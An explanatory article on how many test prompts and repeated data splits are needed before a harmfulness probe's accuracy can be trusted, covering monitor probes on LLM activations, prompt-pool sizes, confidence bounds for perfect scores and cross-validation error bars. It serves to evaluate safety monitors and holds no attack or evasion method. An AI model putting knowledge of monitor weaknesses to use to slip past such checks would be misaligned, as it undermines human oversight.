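# How many test prompts and repeated splits are needed before a harmfulness probe's accuracy can be trusted

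## What is a harmfulness probe, and how is it usually tested?

A harmfulness probe is a small classifier that reads a large language model's internal activations and predicts whether the prompt is harmful. Most probes are linear, with one weight for each activation plus an offset. Developers and outside auditors want them as monitors because the model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, uses 0.1% of the main model's computation as an illustrative figure for a simple probe, whereas running the smaller model Claude 3.5 Haiku as a filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25%.

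A probe learns from prompts labelled harmful or harmless. Many researchers train and test on a few hundred of these and report scores at or near 100%. The reliability of such a score depends partly on how many prompts the researchers tested on and how they split the data between training and testing, and largely on where the prompts came from.

### From a prompt to a score

A language model breaks a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer produces a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token. To build a probe, a researcher picks one layer, runs each labelled prompt through the model and keeps one vector per prompt. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, averages the vectors of the last 8 tokens, which gives 3,584, 4,096 or 5,120 numbers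 depending on the model. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) uses only the last token's vector from the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B and feeds its 4,096 numbers to a small neural network rather than a linear classifier.

These choices can lead to probes that measure quite different things, even when their scores are the same. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, compared two ways of reducing a prompt to one vector at the same layer: using the last token, and taking the maximum of each coordinate over the prompt's tokens. Both separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, but the directions they produced were about 73 degrees apart.

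The vector, call it x, now has to become a verdict. Logistic regression learns a weight vector w, as long as x, and an offset b, and computes the score

s(x) = w · x + b

The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the score s into a probability, and the usual rule labels a prompt harmful when that probability exceeds one half, which happens when s is above zero. The points where s equals zero form a flat boundary through the activation space. The sign of s shows which side of the boundary a prompt is on, and the size of s is proportional to the prompt's distance from it.

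A difference of class means is simpler still. The researcher averages the vectors of the harmful training prompts (μ_H) and of the harmless ones (μ_N), and takes the direction from one average to the other, rescaled to length one:

w = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

The score, w · x, ranks prompts. Labeling them also requires a threshold, such as the point halfway between the two averages.

Either way, the probe's accuracy on its own training prompts is poor evidence that it works. With 4,096 weights and 320 training prompts, a flat boundary can almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. (This holds for any set of points in general position when there are no more points than dimensions plus one.) Researchers therefore penalise large weights (regularisation) and judge the probe on prompts it has not seen.

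### Accuracy, ranking and false alarms

Accuracy is the share of test prompts that the probe labels correctly. It combines two kinds of error, missing harmful prompts and flagging harmless ones, that matter differently to whoever runs the monitor. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. Moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error usually increases the other.

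AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises how well a probe ranks prompts over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. A test set of 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts has 1,600 such pairs, and AUROC is the fraction in which the harmful prompt scores higher, with ties counting half. A probe with an AUROC of 1 can still mislabel prompts if its threshold doesn't separate the harmless scores from the harmful ones. Any probe that labels every test prompt correctly has an AUROC of 1.

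Most real traffic is harmless, so a monitor that flags even a few per cent of harmless prompts raises many false alarms. Evaluations therefore often report a stricter figure, the true positive rate (TPR) at a threshold where the false positive rate (FPR) is 1%. This figure often differs between probes with similar AUROCs. Llorente-Saguer fitted directions in 12 models by two methods, with average AUROCs of 0.982 and 0.975. At 1% FPR, the first method caught 79.7% of harmful prompts and the second 70.6%. ShieldGemma, a safety classifier with 9 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.939 on the same prompts but caught only 30.4% of the harmful ones.

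This stricter figure is unreliable on small test sets. A 1% FPR allows two false alarms among 200 harmless prompts, but none among 40. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore gives no TPR at 1% FPR for any evaluation set with fewer than 100 negatives. Even with thousands of test prompts, Cunningham and colleagues considered the TPR at a single FPR too noisy, and instead averaged it over FPRs from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale.

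### Ways of dividing the pool

The prompt pool is the fixed set of labelled prompts from which all training and test sets are drawn. The simplest way to use it is a holdout split, in which the probe is trained on one part and tested once on the rest. *Safety Beyond the Interface* describes a common version that uses 80% of the prompts for training, 10% for validation (choosing settings such as the layer or regularisation strength) and 10% for the final test. The split is stratified, so each part has the same proportion of harmful prompts.

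That split works well for WildJailbreak, one of the datasets in that study, because a tenth of its 261,000 prompts is about 26,000, but a tenth of a 400-prompt pool is only 40. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trains a separate probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, using 10 harmful and 10 harmless prompts per kind, and also divides the data 80-10-10. If the data is divided by prompt, each probe's final test uses only two prompts.

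k-fold cross-validation gets more out of a small pool. The researcher divides it into k equal parts, or folds, trains a probe on all but one of them, tests it on the one left out, and repeats until every fold has served as the test set once. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) uses the standard form for logistic-regression probes: five folds, with about the same proportion of harmful cases in each. Every prompt ends up with exactly one out-of-fold prediction, that is, a prediction by a probe that did not train on it.

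The running example from here on is a pool of 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, split into five stratified folds of 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts each. The first probe trains on 320 prompts and labels the remaining 80, and four more probes do the same for the other folds. In this example, none of the five probes makes a mistake, so the 400 out-of-fold predictions give an accuracy of 100% and an AUROC of 1, with every harmful prompt caught and no false alarms.

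This score comes from testing five probes that probably won't be used. After the test, a researcher will normally train a sixth probe on all 400 prompts and keep that one. It can't be tested on any of those prompts because it was trained on all of them.

The division into folds was also only one of many possible random divisions. Repeated cross-validation shuffles the pool, cuts it into new folds, retrains and tests again. Each re-split gives every prompt another out-of-fold prediction, so ten rounds of 5-fold cross-validation on the example pool would yield 50 probes and 4,000 predictions, all for the same 400 prompts. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) recommends repeated splitting for small datasets because it found, across several kinds of task, that more splits keep making the estimate steadier well after each example has been in a test set once.

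The procedure can be adapted to address specific problems. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) tests one probe with 5-fold cross-validation on each of five subsamples of 122 safe and 122 unsafe prompts. The spread of the 25 test results therefore reflects the choice of subsample as well as the choice of folds. For another probe, the study uses grouped folds, which keep the prose and verse versions of a prompt on the same side of the split so that the probe is not tested on one version of a prompt after training on the other.

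### How small the usual pools are

A pool of 400 prompts is not unusual. Four public prompt sets recur in this literature, and all are small, at least partly because people wrote or selected the prompts by hand. AdvBench, from 2023, has 520 short harmful instructions, according to Young and Moody's (2026) systematic review of such collections, *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) assembled 510 harmful behaviours in *HarmBench*. Of these, 200 are "standard", meaning plain requests with no accompanying document or image and no demand for copyrighted text. Most of the earlier evaluations they surveyed contained fewer than 100 unique behaviours.

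*JailbreakBench* (2024) pairs 100 harmful goals with 100 benign ones on the same topics, such as writing a business model for a fake charity and describing businesses that have misused charitable donations. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) matches its prompts more closely. It contains 250 safe prompts that sound alarming, 25 for each of ten types, and 200 unsafe prompts that differ from safe ones by as few words as possible, such as killing a person instead of killing a Python process.

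Probe studies use these sets alone or in combination. *Skin-Deep* (2026) uses 500 harmful prompts, with 200 from AdvBench, 200 from HarmBench and 100 from BeaverTails, and 500 harmless prompts from Alpaca and OASST, two collections of ordinary instructions. The table lists the prompt sets alongside the number of prompts that four studies used to make their probes.

| Prompt set or probe study | Harmful | Harmless | Source of the count |
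|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | none | Young and Moody |
| HarmBench, standard behaviours | 200 | none | Mazeika and colleagues |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 100 | *JailbreakBench* |
| XSTest | 200 | 250 | Röttger and colleagues |
| Directions fitted on AdvBench and Alpaca | 100 | 100 | Llorente-Saguer |
| Probes trained on XSTest | 200 | 250 | Tsatsos |
| Pool for 5-fold cross-validation | 500 | 500 | *Skin-Deep* |
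| Probes for bioweapons requests | about 35,000 | about 35,000 | Cunningham and colleagues |

The last row shows that prompt sets don't have to be small. Cunningham and colleagues used language models to write far more training prompts than people could write by hand. Academic groups and independent auditors more typically start with a few hundred prompts from public sets.

### Three questions behind one score

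People take a result like the 400 correct predictions to answer at least three questions, and it bears on them very unequally.

One question is how well this particular probe, with its current weights, would do on fresh prompts from the process that produced the pool, with the same authors, topics and habits of phrasing. A holdout split tests this directly, since the tested probe can be the one that goes into use. Cross-validation gives only indirect evidence, because it tests five probes that were trained on most of the same data. Even for this question, how much an error-free run establishes depends on the number of test prompts, and confidence intervals can quantify this.

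A test can also measure how good the training recipe is, meaning the choice of layer, token position, classifier and regularisation, and the number and kind of training prompts. Anyone who has to retrain a probe for each new model, or who claims that one method beats another, cares more about this than about one set of weights. If every recipe scores perfectly, the test can't show which is better. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that, with 100 examples per class, every regularisation strength in the grid reached a cross-validated AUROC of about 1. This included the strongest setting, which had reduced logistic regression to practically the difference of class means. With 2,000 examples, the same study measured a pooled AUROC of 0.741 for the class-mean direction and 0.806 for the learned one, a difference that was not visible in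 the small, easily separated sample.

Re-splitting also varies only the random draw of training prompts from the pool. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) also measures the effect of changing how the pool is generated. For each of six evaluation sets, a language model wrote five different instructions for generating training data, and a second model produced 600 samples from each instruction. With 590 training samples, a probe's AUROC varied across new draws from one instruction's output with a standard deviation of 0.004 to 0.016. Switching between the five instructions moved it by as little as 0.01 on one evaluation set and by as much as 0.23 on another. Re-splitting only one of those five datasets would not reveal the variation between instructions.

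Deployers usually want to know how the probe will do on prompts with other authors, phrasings and kinds of harm. Splitting the pool cannot measure this if the pool contains no such prompts. That requires a new-source test, on a dataset that supplied none of the training prompts. Llorente-Saguer ran one by fitting only on AdvBench and Alpaca and evaluating on HarmBench, JailbreakBench and XSTest. Tsatsos first held out whole types of XSTest prompt, together with their contrasts, and then tested on 2,474 prompts from two other collections. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious prompts performed poorly outside their training distribution, so a new-source test is worth running.

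## What does a perfect score on a few hundred prompts prove, taken at face value?

The most generous way to read a perfect score is as the result of a clean experiment. A researcher freezes the weights of one probe, then collects 400 new prompts, each drawn independently from the traffic the probe will monitor. The probe labels all 400 correctly. The running example falls short of this because cross-validation uses every prompt for both training and testing, and because prompts in a pool often resemble one another. Still, the researcher will hardly learn more from 400 reused and partly similar prompts than from 400 fresh, independent ones, so the ideal case is a sensible place to start.

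### From zero errors to a bound

Let e be the probe's true error rate, meaning the share of prompts it would mislabel over an unlimited supply. It labels any one prompt correctly with probability 1 − e. Because the prompts are independent, the probabilities multiply:

P(no errors on n prompts) = (1 − e)^n

A probe that errs on 1% of prompts has a 1.8% chance of a perfect score on 400 prompts. That chance rises to 13% at an error rate of 0.5%, 37% at 0.25%, and 67% at 0.1%. A perfect score is therefore strong evidence against an error rate of 1% but very little evidence against one of 0.1%.

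To turn this into a single number, find the error rate at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − e)^n = 0.05, so e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 400 prompts this gives 0.75%, a one-sided 95% confidence bound. It is one-sided because it limits the error rate only from above. The 95% means that a researcher who computes bounds this way over many experiments will set them too low at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that this probe's error rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.75%. That claim needs a prior, which comes up below.

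The bound is roughly 3/n, which is easy to work out mentally. This follows because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − e) is close to −e when e is small. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to tests in which a language model produces no harmful output, and credits the general result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

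The formula extends to runs with some errors. If the probe makes k errors, the bound is the value of e at which k or fewer errors would have a 5% chance:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) e^i (1 − e)^(n − i) = 0.05

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i prompts out of n. The 3 in the rule of three becomes about 4.7 for one error and about 7.8 for three. The table gives the exact one-sided 95% bounds for the whole example pool, for one class and for one fold.

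| Test prompts | No errors | One error | Three errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (whole pool) | 0.75% | 1.18% | 1.93% |
| 200 (one class) | 1.49% | 2.35% | 3.83% |
| 80 (one fold) | 3.68% | 5.79% | 9.41% |

The number of prompts can matter more than whether the score is perfect. One error in 400 independent prompts gives a smaller upper bound on the probe's error rate than no errors in 200. Even three errors in 400, an accuracy of 99.25%, give a much smaller upper bound than a perfect score on a fold of 80.

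### Which row applies

The 0.75% bound on the error rate applies to a mix that is half harmful and half harmless, like the pool. It holds even if the probe's error rates on the two classes differ, because for a given average, unequal rates make a perfect score slightly less likely. The false-positive rate matters most on real traffic, and only the 200 harmless prompts test it. Its bound is therefore 1.5%, which would allow about 1,500 false alarms in every 100,000 harmless prompts. The same 1.5% bound applies to the share of harmful prompts that the probe misses. Each bound has 95% confidence separately. For 95% confidence in both at once, each has to be raised to about 1.8%.

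*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the same zero-failure formula and requires the trials to be independent and to come from "the operating distribution", which here means the prompts that the deployed probe will face. If the test prompts come from another source, the bound applies to the error rate on prompts from that source.

Kaur also asks how well a perfect score distinguishes between two possible error rates, using the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a perfect score under the higher rate divided by its probability under the lower one. For 400 prompts and error rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is (0.99/0.995)^400, or about 0.13. A perfect score is therefore about 7.5 times as likely from the better probe, which is useful evidence. For error rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.82, so a perfect score barely favours the better probe. With the 520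 prompts in Kaur's setting, the ratio for these lower rates is 0.77.

### Why the textbook interval and the bootstrap collapse

Many researchers would reach for a different tool here, the normal interval that introductory statistics courses teach, also called the Wald interval. It takes the observed accuracy s and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

s ± 1.96 √(s(1 − s)/n)

The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this for large samples, because the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. But calculating the spread requires the true accuracy, which is unknown, so the formula uses the observed accuracy s instead. When s = 1, the term s(1 − s) is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100% whether the test used 3, 80 or 400 prompts.

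The 95% normal-approximation interval still extends above 100% when the probe makes only a few errors. With one error in 400 prompts, it runs from 99.26% to 100.24%, and with three it reaches 100.10%. The upper limit falls below 100% only when there are at least four errors.

The ordinary bootstrap avoids the normal approximation but has the same problem at a perfect score. The researcher draws 400 results at random from the 400 observed ones, allowing repeats, and computes the accuracy of this resample. After repeating this thousands of times, the researcher takes the middle 95% of the accuracies as the interval. If all 400 observed results are correct, every resample is also entirely correct, so the interval again has no width. With one error in 400, the bootstrap gives an upper limit of 0.75% on the error rate, about half of what sounder methods give.

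This failure is common for good probes. A probe with a true error rate of 0.25% will score 100% on 400 prompts in 37% of experiments, and each time both methods will return an interval that excludes the true error rate. A "95%" interval from either method therefore contains the true rate at most 63% of the time for this probe.

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated how often confidence intervals contain the true accuracy, using 10 to 250 test items and true accuracies from 50% to 95%. At the higher accuracies and with fewer than 50 items, the normal interval often contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and for some combinations 60% or less. The bootstrap's coverage was also erratic, and rarely reached the nominal 95% when the true accuracy was 95%. Anglin proposes adding one invented success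 and one invented failure to the data before resampling. For the example pool, this gives an upper limit on the error rate of about 0.75% instead of zero. The method did well throughout the simulations, but they did not test accuracies above 95%, and the probes at issue here are near-perfect.

### Three intervals that survive a perfect score

The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but uses it differently. For each candidate error rate e, it works out the standard error that e itself would imply, and keeps e if the observed error rate k/n is within 1.96 of those standard errors. An error rate of 0.5% implies some spread even if the sample happens to contain no errors, so the interval can't collapse. Writing ê for k/n and z for 1.96, the two-sided 95% limits are

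[ê + z²/(2n) ± z √(ê(1 − ê)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

With no errors, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²), or roughly 3.84/n.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities with no normal approximation. Its upper limit is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower limit is the rate at which k or more would. Software usually finds these limits from the beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1:

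lower = 2.5% point of Beta(k, n − k + 1); upper = 97.5% point of Beta(k + 1, n − k)

With no errors, the two-sided interval runs from zero to 1 − 0.025^(1/n). Its upper limit uses 2.5% where the earlier bound used 5%, because the interval splits its 5% allowance between the two ends. The bounds in the earlier table are one-sided Clopper-Pearson bounds.

A Bayesian interval begins with a prior, a distribution that expresses how plausible each error rate was before the test. If the prior is Beta(a, b), the distribution after k errors in n prompts is

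Beta(a + k, b + n − k)

and the central 95% of this distribution is a two-sided credible interval. The usual neutral choice is Beta(1, 1), which treats all error rates from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After 400 correct labels it becomes Beta(1, 401). Given that prior, one may say that the error rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.74%, and its expected value is 1/402, or about 0.25%.

| Method, with no errors | Sides | Upper limit, n = 400 | n = 200 | n = 80 |
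|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal or ordinary bootstrap | two | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wilson | two | 0.95% | 1.88% | 4.58% |
| Clopper-Pearson | two | 0.92% | 1.83% | 4.51% |
| Bayesian, Beta(1, 1) | two | 0.92% | 1.82% | 4.45% |
| Clopper-Pearson (rule of three) | one | 0.75% | 1.49% | 3.68% |
| Bayesian, Beta(1, 1) | one | 0.74% | 1.48% | 3.63% |

The three two-sided methods agree to within a few hundredths of a percentage point at n = 400. One-sided and two-sided limits differ by more, so a report that states "an error rate below 0.75% with 95% confidence" should say that the bound is one-sided. A one-sided bound is usually the natural choice after a perfect score, since the score is consistent with an error rate of zero.

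The central 95% Bayesian interval for accuracy leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end, so it stops at 99.994% and excludes 100%, even though the probe made no mistakes. A one-sided interval that leaves out only the low end would include 100%.

The choice of prior also matters more at a perfect score than elsewhere. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), is another common neutral choice. It puts more weight on very low and very high error rates, and its one-sided limit for the example is 0.48% instead of 0.74%. Both limits follow correctly from their priors, but the lower one is less reliable in repeated use. A probe with a true error rate of 0.5% would score perfectly in 13% of experiments, and each time the Jeffreys limit would be too low. Clopper-Pearson is safer for a bound that has to hold up in an audit, because it provides at least the stated confidence for every true error rate.

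### How the methods perform in simulated evaluations

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) makes the strongest case in this field against the normal interval. Its full title limits the advice to evaluations with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", which includes most of the prompt pools used for probes. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each one, they simulated 200 test sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in all. They then computed intervals by each method and measured coverage, the proportion of intervals that contained the true accuracy.

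With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Its coverage was even lower with fewer questions, and the bootstrap's coverage was also too low. Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to their stated confidence even on the smallest test sets. Clopper-Pearson coverage never fell below the stated level, but the intervals were wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, either of which takes only a line or two of Python. In real results from a 20-question tool-use benchmark, some normal intervals had zero width and others extended above 100%.

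The drop in coverage from 95% to 92.5% is an average over accuracies from 0 to 1, most of which are far from the edge where the normal interval breaks down. A classifier with 99% accuracy has a 37% chance of a perfect score on 100 test questions, so the normal interval can contain its true accuracy at most 63% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues also ran simulations at fixed accuracies, but the highest was 95%. Their experiments therefore understate the problem for harmfulness probes, and calculating (1 − e)^n is a better guide.

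Their objection to Clopper-Pearson also doesn't hold at a perfect score, where the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval is slightly narrower than Wilson's. Anglin considers Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Agresti-Coull, a simplified relative of Wilson, all reasonable, and for the example pool, choosing between Wilson and Clopper-Pearson makes almost no difference. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran separate simulations for evaluations with fewer than 100 items, about the size of one fold here, and also warns against bootstrap intervals.

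### Where normal-theory standard errors hold

Bowyer and colleagues were answering advice from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Many researchers reported benchmark scores without their uncertainty, and Miller, of Anthropic, wanted them to include it. The paper treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from an unseen, unlimited population of questions, and uses the CLT to estimate how far the observed average may be from the population's average. This method requires "a large number of questions" and scores with finite variance, which right-or-wrong scores always have. When both conditions hold, Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages.

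This approach is appealing because the same few formulas handle fractional and right-or-wrong scores, related questions, comparisons of two models on the same questions, and planning how large a benchmark should be. Based on a worked example of such planning, Miller suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions, well above the size of most probe test sets.

In that setting the normal interval is fine. For a model that answers 65.5% of 5,000 questions correctly, the normal interval runs from 64.18% to 66.82% and the Wilson interval from 64.17% to 66.81%. Bowyer and colleagues accept that CLT methods usually suffice when their assumptions hold, but decline to name a sample size above which this is the case. They argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and do no worse on large samples.

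For probes, the number of errors is a better guide to whether the normal approximation works than the number of prompts. The approximation needs a fair number of both correct and incorrect labels, and a near-perfect probe makes very few errors. If a probe labels all 5,000 prompts in a test set correctly, the normal interval still has zero width, while the rule of three allows an error rate of up to 0.06%. Miller's formulas therefore suit a probe that gets 85% of several thousand prompts right, but not one that gets 400 out of 400.

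Another part of Miller's analysis does carry over to small test sets with perfect scores. It divides the variance of a benchmark score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from randomness in the model's answers. Asking a language model the same question several times and averaging its scores reduces the second part. A probe with frozen weights has no such randomness, because it gives the same label whenever it reads the same activations. All the uncertainty in its score comes from the choice of prompts, so running it again on the same 400 does not change the 0.75% bound.

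## What does cross-validation estimate, and why do its folds give poor error bars?

The 0.75% bound applies to one frozen probe tested on 400 fresh prompts. In the example, the 400 correct predictions came from five probes trained on overlapping parts of the pool, so it is less clear which probe's error rate they measure and how much independent evidence they provide.

### One probe's error and the average over many

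Suppose the researcher now trains the final probe on all 400 prompts. This probe has a fixed but unknown error rate on fresh prompts from the same source. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, call this rate Err_XY because it depends on the features X (here, the activations) and labels Y in the training data. Another 400 prompts from the same source would have produced a slightly different probe with a slightly different error rate. The average error rate over all such samples is Err, which describes the training recipe at this sample size.

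A deployer wants to know Err_XY, the error of the probe trained on this particular dataset. Bates and colleagues prove that in one setting, cross-validation estimates Err, the average error across training sets, more precisely than it estimates Err_XY, even though it uses the data that trained the final probe. The setting is ordinary least squares regression with squared-error loss and normally distributed noise of constant variance. For fixed features, the fitted coefficients are then statistically independent of the residuals, the gaps between observed and fitted values. The model's true error depends only on the coefficients, and the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, so the estimate carries no information about whether this fit came out better or worse than usual for these features. Cross-validation on a second dataset, with the same features and new noise, would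 be just as informative about the first model.

The paper does not prove this for regularised logistic regression, the usual probe. In simulations of unregularised logistic regression, the estimate had a small correlation with Err_XY and was again slightly more precise for Err. In a simulation of ridge regression, which penalises large weights, the correlation rose to about 15% at the stronger penalties. Cross-validation of a regularised probe may therefore provide a little information about the final weights, but probably more about the training procedure.

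The gap between the two error rates is often small. It becomes negligible as the sample grows if the number of features stays fixed, but a probe with 4,096 features and 320 training prompts is far from that case. A near-perfect average also limits how many training samples can yield a bad probe. If Err is 0.5%, at most one training sample in ten can yield a probe with an error rate of 5% or more, because no probe can have a negative error rate to offset it.

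The final probe is also trained on 400 prompts instead of 320. More training data usually helps, so cross-validation tends to slightly underestimate the final probe's accuracy.

### How often the usual intervals miss

To put an error bar on a cross-validation score, researchers commonly record e_i = 1 for each wrong out-of-fold prediction and e_i = 0 for each right one. They take the average ē, and compute a standard error as if the n results were independent:

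SE = √[Σ(e_i − ē)² / (n − 1)] / √n

The interval is ē plus or minus a multiple of SE, 1.96 for 95% confidence and 1.645 for 90%. Some researchers instead compute SE as the standard deviation of the five folds' accuracies divided by √5, which also assumes independence, but between folds.

Bates and colleagues tested the first kind of interval in a simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 features, using a logistic regression whose penalty sets most weights to zero. The 90% intervals missed the true error rate 31% of the time instead of the intended 10%. They would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach 90% coverage.

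The table gives more of the paper's classification results, again for intervals that should miss their target 10% of the time. The target is the error of the model trained on the whole sample. The last column is for nested cross-validation, a remedy explained below.

| Classifier and data | Observations | Features | True error | Usual interval misses | Nested interval misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
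| Logistic, simulated, weak signal | 100 | 20 | 39.1% | 18% | 8% |
| Logistic, simulated, stronger signal | 100 | 20 | 28.7% | 14% | 5% |
| Sparse logistic, simulated | 90 | 1,000 | 41.3% | 28% | 13% |
| Sparse logistic, simulated | 200 | 1,000 | 25.6% | 21% | 8% |
| Sparse logistic, corn or oats from radar | 50 | 174 | 10.6% | 14% | 8% |
| Sparse logistic, corn or oats from radar | 100 | 174 | 9.5% | 12% | 9% |

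The usual intervals do worst when there are many more features than observations, as is the case for most harmfulness probes. They do best on the crop data, where the classifier is right about 90% of the time. Even that classifier errs much more often than a near-perfect probe, so we can't tell from the table how badly a probe's intervals would miss.

### Why the folds are not independent

Any two training sets in 5-fold cross-validation share three of the five folds, so two probes in the running example have 240 of their 320 training prompts in common. If those 240 prompts give a poor boundary, both probes will tend to make more errors. Prompts within a fold are linked even more directly, because a single probe labels all 80 of them.

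Each prompt is also used for both testing and training. A strangely worded harmful prompt may cause an error when it is in the test fold, and it may also shift the boundaries of the four probes trained on it.

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-fold Cross-Validation*, showed that three numbers describe all of this dependence. As Bates and colleagues present it, a₁ is the variance of a single e_i, a₂ is the covariance between two errors in the same fold, and a₃ is the covariance between two errors in different folds. For n prompts and K folds, the variance of the cross-validation estimate is

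Var(ē) = (1/n) a₁ + ((n/K − 1)/n) a₂ + ((n − n/K)/n) a₃

The usual standard error includes only the first term. For 400 prompts and five folds the formula becomes

Var(ē) = 0.0025 a₁ + 0.1975 a₂ + 0.8 a₃

Very small covariances can therefore account for most of the true variance. If a₃ is 1% of a₁ and a₂ is zero, the true variance is already 4.2 times what the usual formula gives. In the simulation with 90 observations, the usual variance estimate was too small by a factor of about 2.65, so the intervals were too narrow by the square root of that, about 1.6.

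The obvious remedy is to estimate a₂ and a₃ from the observed errors and add the missing terms. Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no unbiased estimator of Var(ē) exists if the researcher has only one run of cross-validation and wants a method that works for every distribution. The reason is mostly a matter of counting. Variance is quadratic in the errors, so the useful raw material consists of products of errors. Let μ be the expected error rate. The products have these expected values:

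- an error times itself: a₁ + μ²
- two errors from the same fold: a₂ + μ²
- two errors from different folds: a₃ + μ²

An estimator can average each type of product and combine the averages with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. Its expected value is

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)μ²

To match Var(ē), the weights must equal the three coefficients in the variance formula, which add up to 1. But to remove μ², the weights must add up to 0, so they can't do both. With a single run, the researcher therefore can't distinguish a high underlying error rate from errors that rise and fall together. The theorem doesn't rule out estimators with a small bias or methods that train more probes.

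### Nested cross-validation

Bates and colleagues take the second route. Nested cross-validation repeats the whole procedure inside parts of the pool and checks how far its estimates fall from results on prompts it hasn't used. With five folds, the example pool would go through these steps:

1. Set aside one fold of 80 prompts.
2. Run 4-fold cross-validation on the other 320. Each inner probe trains on 240 prompts and labels 80, and the average error is the inner estimate.
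3. Train a probe on all 320 prompts and test it on the 80 set aside. This gives the outer error rate.
4. Square the difference between the inner estimate and the outer error rate. Call this a.
5. Divide the sample variance of the 80 outer errors by 80. Call this b.
6. Repeat for the other folds and for many random re-splits, then subtract the average b from the average a.

The result estimates the mean squared error of cross-validation, that is, the average squared distance between its estimate and the true error rate of the probe trained on the same data. The subtraction is necessary because the outer error rate comes from only 80 prompts and is itself noisy. In symbols,

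E[(inner − true)²] = E[(inner − outer)²] − E[(outer − true)²]

This identity holds because the 80 outer prompts are not used in the inner estimate. The method takes the square root of the estimated mean squared error, rescales it slightly for sample size, and uses the result in place of SE in the interval. It also corrects the centre of the interval for the smaller training sets, and it keeps the standard error between SE and √K times SE. The upper limit is the standard error that would apply if only n/K of the observations were independent.

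Bates and colleagues needed about 200 random re-splits for a stable answer. Cao and Stringer (2026), in *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression*, count 3,000 model fits for five folds and 200 repeats, and call this amount of computation extraordinary. The computation is modest for a linear probe, because the researcher extracts the activations once and refits only the classifier. Bates and colleagues' example with 1,000 features took about 10 seconds on a personal computer. Cao and Stringer derive a formula that needs only one fit, but it applies to penalised linear regression with squared loss, so it wouldn't give the accuracy of a logistic probe.

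AUROC needs an extra step because it scores pairs of prompts, so there is no separate error for each prompt. *Confidence Intervals for the Cox Model Test Error from Cross-Validation* (Sun and Tibshirani, 2022) addresses the same problem for the concordance index, a related ranking measure for models that predict survival times. Sun and Tibshirani estimated the index's variance in the outer fold with a jackknife, a method based on how much the score changes when each observation's weight changes slightly. In simulations, their nested intervals had adequate coverage, while the usual intervals missed the true value too often, particularly when there were more features than observations.

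### Intervals that rely on stability

Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020) prove in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* that the ordinary intervals from a single run of cross-validation approach their stated coverage as the sample grows, provided that the training method is stable. Roughly, a method is stable if replacing one training prompt barely changes the loss on other prompts, and if this effect shrinks fast enough as the sample grows.

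They also target a different error rate, the k-fold test error, which is the average true error rate of the models trained during cross-validation. In the example, this is the average for the five probes trained on 320 prompts each, and it excludes the final probe. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) explains that limit theorems for cross-validation may target either this average or its expected value over new samples.

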